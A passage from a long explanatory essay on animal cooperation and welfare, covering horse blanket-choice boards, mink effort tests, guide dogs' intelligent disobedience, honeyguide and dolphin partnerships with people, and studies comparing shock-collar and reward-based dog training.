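A handler also knows the weather and could have given away the expected answer, as people once did to Clever Hans. A larger follow-up, *The effect of weather conditions on the preference in horses* (Mejdell, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2019), makes this less likely. It covered 355 tests with 23 trained horses. Each horse spent two hours outdoors, then stood loose three metres from two boards. Below −10°C the horses chose a blanket in 80% to 90% of tests, and above 20°C they never did. But the horses differed. Of those that usually went without a blanket, one asked for a blanket in 88% of its tests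 and another in 22%. On a sunny day at −5°C, four of six horses asked to have their blankets off, although an owner feeling the cold beside them would have suggested keeping them on.

The horses' choices depended somewhat on whether they were already wearing a blanket. In calm, cloudy, dry weather, horses wearing blankets were evenly split on keeping them at 6°C, while horses without them were evenly split on getting one at −2°C. The horses may have tended to stick with what they had, but some of the blanketed horses also had clipped coats and would have felt the cold more.

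A horse that communicates using boards can answer only the questions people thought to ask. It has no board for saying that a blanket rubs its shoulder, so if it asks to have the blanket taken off, the owner has to guess whether it is hot or sore.

### How hard will an animal work for it?

A choice between two boards shows which option an animal prefers, but not by how much. Researchers can measure that by putting a price on the options. The price is usually effort, such as pressing a lever or pushing a heavy door, and the question is how quickly the animal gives up as the price rises. *Elasticity* is the economists' measure of this:

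elasticity = proportional change in visits ÷ proportional change in price

Suppose a door becomes twice as heavy. An animal whose visits fall from 20 a day to 18 is treating what lies behind the door as close to a necessity, while one whose visits fall to 8 is treating it as a luxury. On the logarithmic scale researchers use, the elasticities are about −0.15 and −1.3, respectively.

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, gave 16 mink an ordinary farm cage connected to seven extra compartments. Six held a shallow pool, a raised platform, new objects, a hay nest, toys and a tunnel, and the seventh was empty. Over six weeks the researchers weighted the doors with up to 1.25 kilograms. The pool ranked first however they calculated value, including by total effort spent and by the heaviest door pushed. They then shut the mink out of some compartments for a day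 at a time. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose in the minks' urine by 34% when they lost the pool and by 50% when they lost their food. It didn't rise when they lost the hay nest or the empty compartment. These mink came from stock that farmers had bred in cages for over seventy generations.

The cortisol result is a little less striking than it sounds, because activity can raise cortisol, and the mink that became more active when they couldn't reach the pool also showed larger rises. It is also unclear why the mink wanted the pool. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough thought they wanted to swim. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review for the European Food Safety Authority, accepts that mink work hard for open water. But it also describes studies in which they swam for less than a minute at a time, worked just as hard for a running wheel, and used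 small pools most when these had partly frozen over. The reviewers think exploring may matter more to mink than swimming does. In two experiments, mink with water did less pacing and other repetitive movement, but in two others water made no difference.

*Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* points out another weakness of effort tests. An animal in a bare cage may enjoy pressing the lever for its own sake, which would make the reward look more valuable than it is.

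Still, these tests come closer than anything else here to quantifying the participation condition. To find out whether a dog works for the ball or the praise, a handler could make each harder to get and see which the dog gives up first. The handler could even add weight to the exit door to see how hard the dog will push to leave.

### Signals for "ready" and "stop"

Some trainers teach an animal a signal, which they call a start button, to start an unpleasant procedure and to interrupt it. The dog-training publisher CattleDog Publishing recommends a chin rest. The dog puts its chin in the person's hand to show that it is ready, and lifts it to ask for a break. In the Humane Society of Huron Valley's *Operation Cooperative Canine*, the person practises by reaching toward the dog with nail clippers while the dog holds the position, and stops reaching as soon as the dog moves away. Over many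 sessions, the person gradually does more.

Treats reinforce the dog for keeping its chin down, and relief reinforces it for lifting its chin, but the relief comes only if the person stops clipping. If the person keeps clipping, chin lifting should fade through extinction. The dog will then have to find another way to make the clipping stop, and biting is an effective one.

AVSAB's *Consent at the Vet* (2025), a set of training notes, says that letting animals opt out reduces stress and builds trust. This fits what a trainer would expect, but the notes are advice rather than a trial. "Consent" is also a strong word for what happens, since the dog agrees to the next few seconds of handling in return for a treat, without knowing what the vaccine is for. If the vet will hold the dog down anyway whenever it refuses, the dog gains very little from being able to signal, even though the vet learns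 something useful.

A dog that can stop the clippers by lifting its chin also gives its handler information that a restrained dog doesn't. If it lifts its chin every time the clippers reach the left back foot, that foot may hurt.

### A guide dog that won't go forward

Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse some orders. A blind handler listens to the traffic, decides when to cross and says "forward". If a quiet electric car is coming, the dog should stay where it is. Guide-dog schools call this intelligent disobedience, and it also covers hazards such as platform edges and branches that a dog could walk under but a person couldn't.

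Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse an unsafe command by staging the danger. A trainer tells the dog to go while a colleague drives a car across the path, then stops or backs away with the dog and rewards it for moving with them. After enough repetitions, the dog responds to the approaching car instead of the command. It doesn't need to understand road safety or know that its handler can't see.

A guide dog's handler knows the route and the dog can see the traffic, so neither could safely reach the destination alone. When the dog refuses to go forward, the handler can't tell from the refusal alone whether it has noticed a car, a hole or some food. The handler has to listen or feel ahead with a foot before repeating the order.

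A needless stop wastes a few seconds, but a missed one can kill both the handler and the dog, so a handler should tolerate many needless stops. Punishing them would be a serious mistake, because the dog can't tell a scolding for stopping at nothing from a scolding for stopping at a car the handler didn't hear, and both teach it to walk on. Such a refusal also shouldn't be counted as exit, since the dog is doing its job when it declines to move.

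### Promises, reasons and next year

Some of the Eswatini honey-hunters talk to the bird as they follow it, saying things like "show me the honey, I will harvest and save some for you". The bird can't understand the offer. It hears a human voice, which is worth following if similar voices have led to wax before, but it can't tell from the voice whether the hunter plans to leave twice as much as usual or nothing.

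Every signal in these partnerships works because of what has followed it in the past. The closest thing to a promise is the whistle that some falconers pair with food, but a falconer can't use it to tell the bird that the reward will change. A falconer who decides to double the food from tomorrow has to start giving the larger portion and wait for the bird to notice, which won't work if the bird has already left.

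Handlers can't explain their reasons to animals either. They can't tell a dog that an injection will prevent a disease, or that searching an empty school matters because one day it might not be empty. They have to give some immediate reward instead. Animals also can't tell people in words what they notice or feel, such as when a guide dog sees a car or a horse is sore.

Partners with no shared language also can't agree on terms for the distant future, because the person can't tell the animal what is being offered. An owner may intend to give a working dog a comfortable retirement, and may later do so, but the prospect can't make the dog search any harder today. The retirement doesn't help meet the participation condition until the dog is experiencing it. Some animals can wait for a reward or prepare for a later need, but even an animal that could plan for next year would need some way of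 learning what was on offer.

A person who shares no language with an animal has to earn its trust by acting consistently. If honey hunters leave wax for the honeyguide after nearly every hunt, or a handler stops the clippers every time the animal lifts its chin, the animal can learn to count on this without a promise. That takes many repetitions, and each time the person has to give something up before knowing whether it will help.

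## What do wild partners show, where nobody holds the animal?

Some honey-hunters don't try to reward honeyguides reliably. Wood, Pontzer and colleagues (2014), in *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions*, found that the Hadza of northern Tanzania hid, buried or burned leftover honeycomb so that the bird would stay hungry and guide them again. The birds kept guiding them, though nobody owns, feeds or confines a honeyguide. If poor rewards were enough to drive a partner away, these birds should have left long ago.

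### What the bird and the hunter gain

Honeyguides raised the Hadza's rate of finding bees' nests by 560%, and the nests the birds showed them also yielded more than those they found alone. Wood and colleagues estimate that the Hadza got 8–10% of their diet with the birds' help.

The bird gets wax from the partnership. It eats mostly insects and rarely reaches wax without people, who use smoke to calm the bees and axes to open the tree. Van der Wal and colleagues note that nobody has measured precisely how much the bird benefits.

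A honeyguide's outside option is to live on insects and get very little wax, so it could stop guiding and survive. But guiding requires only some time, energy and risk, and the bird has hardly any other way to get wax. Even a fair chance of scraps may be enough to meet the participation condition.

Burning the wax is stingy, but it's hard to call it coercion, because the bird can still eat whatever it would have eaten if the hunters had never come. Without them, the wax would have stayed inside the nest. A captive animal can't go and find its own food when its keeper withholds it.

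### Generous hunters and stingy ones

Yao honey-hunters in Mozambique set out a pile of wax for the honeyguide near the nest they have just harvested. They believe that a bird they don't reward will become less helpful. Hadza hunters believe more or less the opposite, that rewarding the bird makes it less helpful.

In *Understanding the mutualistic interaction between greater honeyguides and four co-existing human cultures*, Laltaika (2020) interviewed honey-hunters in northern Tanzania. Among the Hadza, 97% said they withheld wax from the birds, as did 75% of the Ndorobo, 62% of the Sonjo and 33% of the Maasai. The Ndorobo also use a trick that doesn't require hiding anything. When the bird stops at a nest, they pretend not to see the nest and walk on, and the bird usually leads them to another. Laltaika joined two Ndorobo hunts led by a honeyguide and saw this on both.

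Many of these hunters seem only to delay the bird's reward when they withhold it. All the Maasai and Ndorobo in the survey, and 25 of the 29 Hadza, said that a hunter should reward the bird after the last nest. But Wood and colleagues found that the Hadza didn't actively reward the birds. Customs may differ between camps, or people may describe a kinder custom than the one they follow.

It isn't clear that keeping a honeyguide hungry works. In Laltaika's survey, 84% of hunters thought that an unrewarded bird would lead them to more nests, but the survey didn't test that belief. A falconer can check a bird's flying weight on a scale, but a honey-hunter can't tell how hungry a honeyguide is, and the next bird to guide him may not be the one whose wax he burned.

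Stinginess seems to do little harm to cooperation, though. In the experiments with recorded calls, honeyguides readily answered the local call both in Yao country, where hunters reward them well, and in Hadza country, where hunters give them less.

One reason may be that the Hadza don't manage to withhold all the wax. Crumbs fall on the ground, so a bird may find some after one hunt and none after the next, and behaviour that is rewarded only some of the time is slow to fade. Another reason is that there are so many birds. A Yao honey-hunter ranges over more than 812 square kilometres, according to *To Bees or Not to Bees*. Researchers in the same reserve estimated about 16.6 honeyguides per square kilometre. At that density his range would hold more than 13,000 of them, so losing the help of one he cheated would hardly affect him.

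### Birds that wait for another bird to guide

Hunters who leave a lot of wax create a different problem. The Yao sometimes leave as much as 1.5 kilograms, roughly thirty times the weight of a honeyguide. The bird that led them there can't eat it all or defend it, so others can feed without guiding the hunters.

Many honeyguides look for wax without guiding hunters to bees' nests. Cram, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Guides and cheats*, went out with Yao hunters and identified 91 individual birds, mostly by coloured leg rings. Birds guided in 69 of 180 encounters. In the other 111, they turned up without guiding, usually to look for wax. Of the 91 birds, 47 never guided, 9 always did and 35 sometimes did.

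The guides and the scroungers are mostly the same birds on different days, since individuals showed very little consistency from one encounter to the next. The researchers met each bird only twice on average, and a bird that scrounged both times might well have guided on a third, so the birds seen only scrounging were not necessarily cheats. Among the exceptions were the lightest females, which almost never guided, perhaps because they were busy looking for other birds' nests to lay their eggs in.

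Honeyguides seem to guide because the guide gets the best of the wax, even though any bird that turns up can eat some. They prefer fresh white comb, and the first bird to arrive takes it. At 23 nests where the researchers knew which bird had guided, they trapped the birds that came to feed. The guide arrived first at nine, or 39%. About two dozen honeyguides would have heard the hunters on a typical trip, and if each had been equally likely to arrive first, the guide would have done so about 6% of the time.

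Other animals may make honeyguides even more likely to guide, by eating the wax left for them. For *When wax wanes* (2022), Lloyd-Jones, St Clair and colleagues put cameras at 26 piles of wax left in the Yao manner. Ten species ate the wax, including baboons, honey badgers and mongooses. Honeyguides ate at 23 of the piles and were the first to feed at 18. Larger animals then arrived, and baboons finished the pile on four of their seven visits. The researchers estimate that about half the piles were gone within two days.

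One would expect this to hurt the partnership, since it takes food from the birds. But it mainly takes food from latecomers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first bird at a pile gets 10 units of food and each later bird gets 6. Guiding costs 2 units. The guide arrives first 40% of the time, and any other given bird does so 3% of the time. If baboons then cut the later birds' share to 3 units, the choice changes:

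| | Later birds get 6 | Later birds get 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 − 2 = 5.6 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 − 2 = 3.8 |
| Let another bird guide | 0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × 6 ≈ 6.1 | 0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × 3 ≈ 3.2 |

Every bird eats less once the baboons come, but guiding becomes a better choice than waiting. The example assumes that if one bird doesn't guide, another will. If all the birds waited, there would be little wax, and guiding would be the better choice even without baboons.

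The field evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. After a major competitor had visited, honeyguides still fed 0.74 times per hour of daylight, compared with 0.92 before. Late birds stayed to pick through the darker comb, although the researchers had predicted they would leave sooner. The cameras alone couldn't show which bird had guided. The trapping study helps with that, though at 14 of its 23 nests another bird reached the wax before the guide did.

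Lloyd-Jones and colleagues suggest that hunters who leave little wax may have the same effect as baboons. If the Hadza leave only scraps, the first bird there eats them and the scroungers get nothing. Withholding wax could then help keep birds guiding by depriving scroungers, rather than by making any particular bird hungry. Nobody has tested this either, but it would explain why guiding survives among peoples who treat the birds so differently.

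### Do unpaid birds take revenge?

In several parts of Africa, people say that a honeyguide cheated of its wax will lead the hunter to a snake, a lion or a buffalo next time. If that were true, the birds would have a way to make hunters leave them wax.

*To Bees or Not to Bees* examines 108 guided hunts in Mozambique in 2018. Four of them ended at a puff adder, a black mamba, a python and a dead galago (a small nocturnal primate) instead of bees. Each time, the bird fell silent on arrival, as it does at bees, so these don't seem to have been chance meetings on the way to a nest. The hunters who say the bird sometimes leads people to other animals are probably right.

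To test whether the birds were punishing hunters, the researchers checked how often hunters in the same area had harvested a nest, and so left wax, over the previous week. On average, they had done so on 31% of hunts in the week before a bird led hunters to another animal, and on 57% in the week before a bird led them to bees. The belief predicts a difference in this direction, but birds led hunters to other animals on only four hunts, so it could easily be chance. The python appeared five minutes after the party had declined to open a nest that the same bird had shown them, a coincidence that a hunter who believed in revenge would have remembered.

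The better argument against the punishment explanation is that punishing a hunter would rarely benefit the bird. The bird would have to recognise the hunter who cheated it, meet him again and frighten him into rewarding it. With thousands of birds in his range, a second meeting is unlikely, and a dead galago wouldn't frighten him much. The researchers think that honeyguides, which have to remember many nest sites, sometimes recall a place where they saw something else. This fits what they observed, but they reached it mainly by ruling out other explanations.

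The belief that honeyguides punish people who leave them no wax may benefit the birds even if it is false. For *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, researchers asked 77 people who had worked with honeyguides what would happen if they left no wax. Sixty-one expected the bird to retaliate, mostly by leading someone to a snake or other danger. All 77 said they rewarded the bird, and 23 gave fear of being led to danger as a reason. Two suspected that adults tell boys the story to make sure they reward the bird.

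Thirty of the 77 said a honeyguide had led them to some other animal at least once. This is consistent with the Mozambican figures, which show 4 cases in roughly 460 guided hunts, with none in about 350 of them. At that rate, about two hunters in five would have been led to another animal at least once after fifty or sixty hunts, which is enough for such stories to persist.

Fear of revenge leads some people to reward the bird, but the Yao believe it is kindly warning them of danger. When the researchers asked 21 Yao hunters why they left wax, all of them said they did it so the bird would keep leading them to bees and warning them.

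### Dolphins that collect their own pay

When the fishers of Laguna cast a net onto a school of mullet, the school breaks up and the dolphins catch fish in the confusion. The fishers don't have to decide whether to reward the dolphins, and they would have to stop casting to withhold the reward.

Cantor (2023), in *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, looked at what fishers and dolphins gain by acting in time with each other. According to Machado and colleagues' summary, when the two acted together, fishers were 17 times more likely to catch any mullet and dolphins were almost three times more likely to hunt actively underwater.

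The evidence on the fishers' side is firmer because researchers can count the fish in a net. The water is too murky to watch the dolphins feed, so the researchers listened for the rapid clicks dolphins make as they close in on prey. These clicks suggest a catch but don't prove one. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales*, a later review, interprets the same figure as meaning that dolphins are nearly three times more likely to hunt successfully, which is a stronger claim than the recordings support.

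Dolphins that fish with people also seem to live longer. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work on one population in which they survived better because they were less likely to drown in fishing gear. This advantage may have little to do with the fish they catch. At Laguna, cooperative dolphins live in partly different areas from the others, so they may spend less time near dangerous nets.

About 60 dolphins live at Laguna, and only some of them work with people. According to da Rosa and colleagues, the fishers call the ones that do "good" dolphins and the rest "bad" ones. The "bad" dolphins feed themselves well without people, so a dolphin that leaves the partnership loses much less than a honeyguide that can no longer get wax.

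The fishers also need a way to share the main beach, which is only about 100 metres long. *Physiological synchrony among human fishers during collective hunting with wild dolphins* describes their informal rules. Places in the water go to whoever comes first, but a fisher who makes a catch with a dolphin's help must give up the spot if others are waiting. Some fishers share a spot and split the money.

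None of this protects them from a shortage of mullet. In *The fate of a century old partnership between humans and dolphins*, Cantor describes simulations in which the partnership's decline could push the dolphin population toward extinction. Reversing a crash in the mullet stock would be very difficult, so Cantor proposes encouraging fishers to work in time with the dolphins and removing illegal fishing gear that kills dolphins. The marine review suggests that the relationship could get worse before it ends. If fish become scarce or the two sides stop coordinating well, only one of them may benefit, or one may start stealing the other's catch.

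These are forecasts, but similar partnerships have already lapsed nearby. Van der Wal and colleagues list five sites in southern Brazil where dolphins and fishers have worked together, only three of which were still active in 2022. At Torres, another Brazilian site, only two dolphins occasionally cooperated, and illegal fishing killed one of them.

### How partnerships have ended

Van der Wal and colleagues say that a partnership with a wild animal needs four things: people who want to take part, animals that want to take part, a suitable environment, and knowledge on each side that fits the other's, such as which call the local honeyguides answer. Losing any of the four can end the partnership.

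The evidence about past endings varies a good deal:

| Partnership | What reportedly ended it | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins and fishers, Moreton Bay, Australia | Settlers killed a dolphin | A historical account |
| Orcas and whalers, Twofold Bay, Australia | Killings, the removal of people, a loss of whales | Histories that stress different causes |
| Wolves and bison hunters, North America | Settlers killed wolves and bison, and killed or drove out the hunters | Indigenous accounts of the cooperation, with few detailed first-hand reports in the scientific literature |
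| Honeyguides and people in some African parks | Authorities removed the people | Several published studies |
| Honeyguides where people stopped answering | The birds gave up | Anecdotes |

At Moreton Bay, Aboriginal fishers splashed the water to show dolphins where the mullet were, and the dolphins drove the fish toward the shore. After European settlers deliberately killed a dolphin, the others reportedly lost interest in cooperating.

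For nearly a century, the orcas of Twofold Bay herded whales toward human hunters, who killed the whales and shared them with the orcas. Van der Wal and colleagues give two accounts of how this stopped. In one, European settlers forced the Indigenous people out of the area. In the other, settlers killed two of the cooperating orcas and many of the rest left. Van der Wal and colleagues also say that commercial whaling had reduced the number of whales, which probably sent the orcas to better hunting grounds. Cram and colleagues mention another cause, the accidental death of one of the most cooperative orcas.

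These accounts could all be partly true. A partnership might lose its people, its best orcas and its whales within a few decades, and any of those losses would have weakened it. But the accounts don't establish which cause was decisive, and the popular idea that the orcas left because someone betrayed them is only one of the explanations.

If the stories of the killings are roughly right, dolphins and orcas seem to have left after people killed one or two of them, whereas honeyguides have put up with hunters who burn their wax. An animal that gets little reward may still do better by staying, but it's hard to see what a fisher could offer to make up for the risk of being killed.

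Another explanation is that killing a cooperative dolphin or orca may remove a teacher as well as frighten the rest, since these animals learn to cooperate with people from one another and only a few do it. Honeyguides, by contrast, seem to be born with the urge to guide, and nearly any of them can do it, so Cram and colleagues think one bird's death would hardly affect the hunters.

Even so, honeyguides may stop guiding if nobody ever follows them. Van der Wal and colleagues mention many reports, which they describe as anecdotal, that the birds no longer guide regularly where people stopped responding generations ago. This makes sense as behavioral extinction, in which an animal stops doing something that brings no reward. A young honeyguide tries to guide, nobody comes, and it learns that chattering at people brings nothing. But in many other parts of Africa the birds still try, although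 the people there have forgotten what the chattering means or no longer care. Perhaps not enough time has passed, or someone still follows them now and then.

Partnerships are difficult to restart once the knowledge of how to cooperate has gone. Wolves have partly recovered in North America, but national parks forbid Indigenous people to hunt there, and the wolves now fear and avoid humans. Van der Wal and colleagues think honeyguide and dolphin partnerships might be recoverable where they lapsed only a generation or two ago, or where people nearby still know what to do.

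### When the people have a better option

The participation condition applies to the people too. A honeyguide's alternatives have probably not improved much in the last century, but a honey-hunter can now buy sugar or keep bees in a hive, and a fisher can buy a bigger net. People have stopped using other working animals for much the same reason, as when engines replaced horses.

It is uncertain how often this has ended a wild partnership. In *Worlds that collide*, Meaux, Brown and colleagues (2025) say that beekeeping has gradually replaced honey-hunting and that fishers cooperate less with dolphins when other methods bring better yields. Van der Wal and colleagues (2022) said only that such changes could draw people away from these partnerships, and that nobody had yet measured the effect.

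Honey-hunters give different reasons for changes in honey-hunting. In Laltaika's interviews, about 40% of the Maasai and Ndorobo who had noticed a change blamed beekeeping. None of the Hadza did, and the hives in their area stood derelict. More than half of the Hadza who had noticed a change blamed a loss of bees through drought and other climate effects. Some people in all four groups blamed livestock herding, which removes the flowers that bees feed on. The people interviewed know the land well, but their views can't show how much each cause contributed.

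Wild honey also still has value when people keep hives. Many people in the region prefer it for medicine and ceremonies. Twenty litres of honeybee honey can earn as much as 10 to 15 days' work at the basic wage, and some hunters would rather trade it for a calf, which is worth more.

Sometimes a third party makes the partnership unattractive to both sides. In Myanmar, river dolphins work with fishers who call them by tapping on the boat. Illegal electric fishing there appears to have depleted the fish and reduced the number of dolphins. The electric fishers' aggression has also discouraged the fishers who work with the dolphins. In Brazil, the commercial fleet can flood the local market with mullet and lower the price a Laguna fisher gets.

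One way to keep people involved is to pay them more, for instance with a higher price for fish caught with dolphins. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that this could attract newcomers interested only in the money, who might overfish or harm the animals. Sellers could also pass off ordinary fish as dolphin-caught, because a mullet caught with dolphins looks the same as any other.

People don't always need to earn money from wild honey to keep hunting it. Eswatini is Africa's third-largest producer of cane sugar, so its people have an easy substitute for honey. Yet 59 of the 80 honey-hunters in the Eswatini study had hunted that year or the year before. Most hunted while doing something else, such as herding cattle or collecting firewood. Only 12 of the 79 who answered a question about honey sales relied heavily on them, and seven of those 12 also kept bees.

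It is mostly a pastime for boys who look after cattle. They learn it from friends, brothers and cousins more often than from their fathers, eat some of the comb on the spot and take the rest home. Several make whistles from a hollow fruit, and two said they sometimes used the plastic ball from a roll-on deodorant when they couldn't find the fruit. These boys enjoy the hunt itself, and cheap sugar doesn't replace that. Laguna also has amateurs who fish with the dolphins all year as a hobby and earn their living elsewhere.

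The Eswatini researchers found most of their hunters through a radio advertisement and included only those who could explain how honey-hunting with a bird works. This sample can show that people still follow the custom, but not how many have given it up. Some of the hunters had stopped going because they moved to a city for work. Of the 80 hunters, 56 expected the partnership to continue, including 30 who thought it would decline, and 21 expected it to disappear.

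The researchers also joined one group on a hunt. The hunters blew their fruit whistles and struck a tree with an axe, but no honeyguide led them to a nest. They harvested a nest anyway, ate some of the honey and sealed the hole with small rocks so that the bees might stay.

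## Does force keep an animal working, and at what cost?

Unlike wild honeyguides, most working animals spend the day near a person who could hurt them or tie them up. Coercion can work, although people often say it doesn't. A few electric shocks can teach a dog within a day to stop chasing something, and loggers in Myanmar have moved timber for more than a century with elephants that people tamed partly by force. But the evidence indicates that force harms the animal, often gets no more obedience than food does, and depends on someone being there to use it.

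Most of the controlled evidence comes from pet dogs. In aversive training, the trainer does something unpleasant, such as jerking the leash after a dog does something wrong or pulling up on the collar until the dog sits. Reward-based training relies on giving or withholding food, play and praise.

### Seven dog schools in Porto

In *Does training method matter?* (2020), Vieira de Castro, Fuchs and colleagues studied 92 dogs at seven schools around Porto, Portugal. The dogs were learning basic skills such as sitting, coming when called and walking on a loose leash. The researchers filmed lessons and counted the techniques used instead of relying on the schools' descriptions. Three schools used no aversive techniques. At two others, 22% and 37% of the techniques were aversive, and at the last two, 76% and 84% were.

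| Average per dog | Reward-based schools (42 dogs) | Mixed schools (22 dogs) | Mostly aversive schools (28 dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip licks per filmed session | 4.1 | 17.8 | 55.9 |
| Yawns per filmed session | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Cortisol in saliva at home (μg/dL) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Cortisol in saliva after a lesson (μg/dL) | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Lip licking and yawning are common signs of stress in dogs. Dogs at the reward-based and mostly aversive schools differed in both, with a Cohen's d of 3.91 for lip licking and 1.37 for yawning. Cohen's d is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals, and researchers often call values above 0.8 large.

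The cortisol figures come from only 31 dogs, partly because many owners couldn't collect the saliva properly. Even so, if we pair each tested dog from the mostly aversive schools with each one from the reward-based schools, the dog from the aversive school had the bigger cortisol rise in about 107 of the 120 pairs. The behaviour counts also have a weakness, because the lead researcher coded three-quarters of the videos for stress behaviours and knew which school was which. Blinding could have only partly solved this, since leash jerks are visible in the videos.

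The dogs later took a test of mood in an unfamiliar room. They learned that a bowl on one side always held sausage and a bowl on the other side never did. Then the researchers put the bowl somewhere in between. A dog in a good mood should run to it as though it probably holds food. Dogs from the mostly aversive schools took longer than dogs from the reward-based schools to reach every bowl, including the one that always held sausage. They may have been pessimistic, less interested in sausage, or warier of crossing a strange room. Vieira de Castro and colleagues infer a less positive mood. They report an effect size (d) of 3.99, which is hard to reconcile with their test statistic of 2.6. With that many dogs, that statistic would usually correspond to a d nearer 0.7.

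*Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*, a systematic review, describes a similar result from 50 matched pairs of dogs. Those whose owners used two or more aversive methods were slower to approach two of the in-between bowls. The review also describes a randomised trial in which trainers rewarded some dogs every time and others only 60% of the time. Both groups learned equally fast, but the dogs rewarded less often became more pessimistic. Disappointment, like pain, may therefore lower a dog's mood, which could be a problem for anyone training detection dogs to tolerate rare rewards.

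Owners in Porto chose their dogs' training schools, so the groups may have differed from the start. They differed in age, breed and whether the household had children. The dogs had similar cortisol levels at home, which somewhat reduces this concern. The study measured how the dogs felt about their lessons but not how well they obeyed afterwards.

### Do electronic collars improve recall?

An electronic collar lets a trainer shock a dog by remote control. China, Mills and Cooper (2020), in *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, compared results for 63 dogs, most of which chased sheep, other animals, cars or joggers. Trainers nominated by collar manufacturers used the collars on 21 dogs and trained another 21 without using them. Reward-based trainers taught the remaining 21. Every dog got up to 150 minutes of training over five days. All the dogs wore a collar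 so that the person scoring the videos couldn't tell the groups apart.

| Response to "come" | Collar trainers, with shocks | Collar trainers, without shocks | Reward-based trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the first command | 71.0% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Did not obey | 2.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Average delay | 1.35 seconds | 1.24 seconds | 1.13 seconds |

The reward-based trainers did best, by about 11 percentage points on the first command. In a commentary, Sargisson and McLean (2021) object that these trainers worked at a different time and place from the others, and that nobody measured the dogs' obedience beforehand. This makes it hard to attribute the whole advantage to their method.

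The comparison between the two groups with the same trainers is more reliable, because the researchers assigned those dogs at random. The collar made no detectable difference to recall, but it may have replaced other kinds of force. Without it, the trainers used the leash as a signal 7.5 times a session, sometimes pulling sharply, compared with 4.2 times with it. The reward-based trainers hardly used the leash.

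People mostly buy these collars to control a dog that is far away and running after something. In this study the dogs were within a metre of the trainer about 70% of the time, and more than five metres away less than 5% of the time. China and colleagues conclude that the collars are unnecessary for teaching recall. Their results support that conclusion at close range, but provide little evidence about a dog at the other end of a field.

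### Shocks against treats when a dog wants to chase

Johnson and Wynne (2024), in *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods*, tested that harder case. They brought 30 dogs to a Florida field where a motor pulled a strip of plastic along the ground, and kept the 19 that chased it consistently. They then randomly assigned those dogs to different methods of learning that "banana" meant stop.

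In one group, the trainer said "banana" and gave a shock when the dog reached the lure. In the other two, the dogs first spent 20 minutes in a pen, hearing "banana" every five seconds as a treat dropped into a metal bowl. Afterwards, when a dog running at the lure crossed a line 23 metres out, the trainer said the word and dropped a treat in the bowl back at the start. One of these groups faced the lure at full speed from the beginning, and the other began with it standing still.

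The shocked dogs stopped running at the lure within one or two sessions. On the test day, all six refrained from chasing it in three tests on the same field, including one with no person nearby. All 11 dogs trained with food chased it every time. If six of the 17 dogs would have stopped chasing regardless of training, the chance of all six being in the shock group would be about 1 in 12,000. Johnson and Wynne had excluded two other dogs that received more than the 20 shocks their ethics committee allowed. If both were counted as failures of the shock training, the chance would still be only about 1 in 1,000.

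In a fourth test, in a new place with a soft toy as the lure, two of the dogs that had been shocked stopped on hearing "banana", two never set off, and two chased the toy. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 67% as the share of dogs that chased the toy, when that is the share that did not.

Critics mostly attack the food training. Bastos, Warren and Krupenye (2024), in *What evidence can validate a dog training method?*, argue that the dogs in the food groups never learned anything to do instead of chasing. *A critique of the “banana” shock collar study*, a blog post revised in November 2026 by an opponent of shock collars, adds that no dog had practised running back 23 metres for food before the lure started moving. The trainer also kept saying the cue word while the dog was enjoying the chase, which may have taught the dog that it could ignore the word. The food groups had one fewer session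 with the lure, and both trainers used electronic collars in their own work. The post calls for the shock collar study to be retracted.

That criticism seems too harsh, since the paper gives enough detail for readers to spot most of these problems. But the critics are right that it tested a weak form of reward training. The dogs enjoy chasing, as sheepdogs do, so a treat has to be more appealing than the chase, while a shock only has to make the chase unpleasant. A shepherd would block the dog's way to the sheep, and Johnson and Wynne could have done much the same by switching off the lure whenever a dog ignored the command. They didn't because they wanted to test one principle at a time. Their experiment therefore shows that shocks can stop a chase quickly, but it doesn't show that gentler methods can't.

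No newer trial has settled the question. *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods* (DeLeeuw and Williams, 2026) describes the lure study as the only published randomised controlled trial so far, although the recall study's comparison with and without collars was also randomised.

Older studies also found that shocks suppress behaviour. Johnson and Wynne describe a test of 42 police dogs that had to stay at heel while a decoy tried to tempt them away. The electronic collar worked for 39 dogs and a pinch collar for 32. In New Zealand, trainers protect live kiwi by shocking hunting dogs for touching stuffed or frozen ones used as bait. Of 55 dogs tested a year later, only 12.7% showed any interest in the bait. Cooper, Mills and China (2021), in *Response*, object that nobody has shown that this avoidance extends to live kiwi. Shocks also may not explain the whole effect,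 because when researchers exposed 114 dogs to sheep in two successive years, the dogs that had never received a shock lost interest as well.

### What else the dog learns

All the dogs given shocks in the lure study yelped. Johnson and Wynne report no other sign of distress, but the dogs moved too fast for anyone to code their ears or posture, and only nine of the 19 gave daily stool samples for measuring cortisol. These limits made the study poorly suited to detecting harm to the dogs' welfare.

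The timing of shocks seems to affect how much stress they cause. In an experiment on laboratory beagles that Johnson and Wynne summarise, one group received shocks for going toward imitation prey, a second for ignoring a command to come, and a third at random. Cortisol rose least in the dogs that could avoid the shock by leaving the prey alone, and most in those that couldn't predict it. Shocks from a pet owner who reacts slowly may seem more random to the dog than shocks from a professional.

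A dog may also connect the pain with the person. *The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* describes a 2004 study of guard dogs in which the shocked dogs seemed to associate their owner's presence with shocks. They appeared more stressed than other guard dogs, even in a park where they had never trained. The difference is more striking because the other dogs' trainers also used harsh methods, including prong collars, beatings and kicks, though the study compared 16 shocked dogs with 15 others.

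### Elephants that spend the night in the forest

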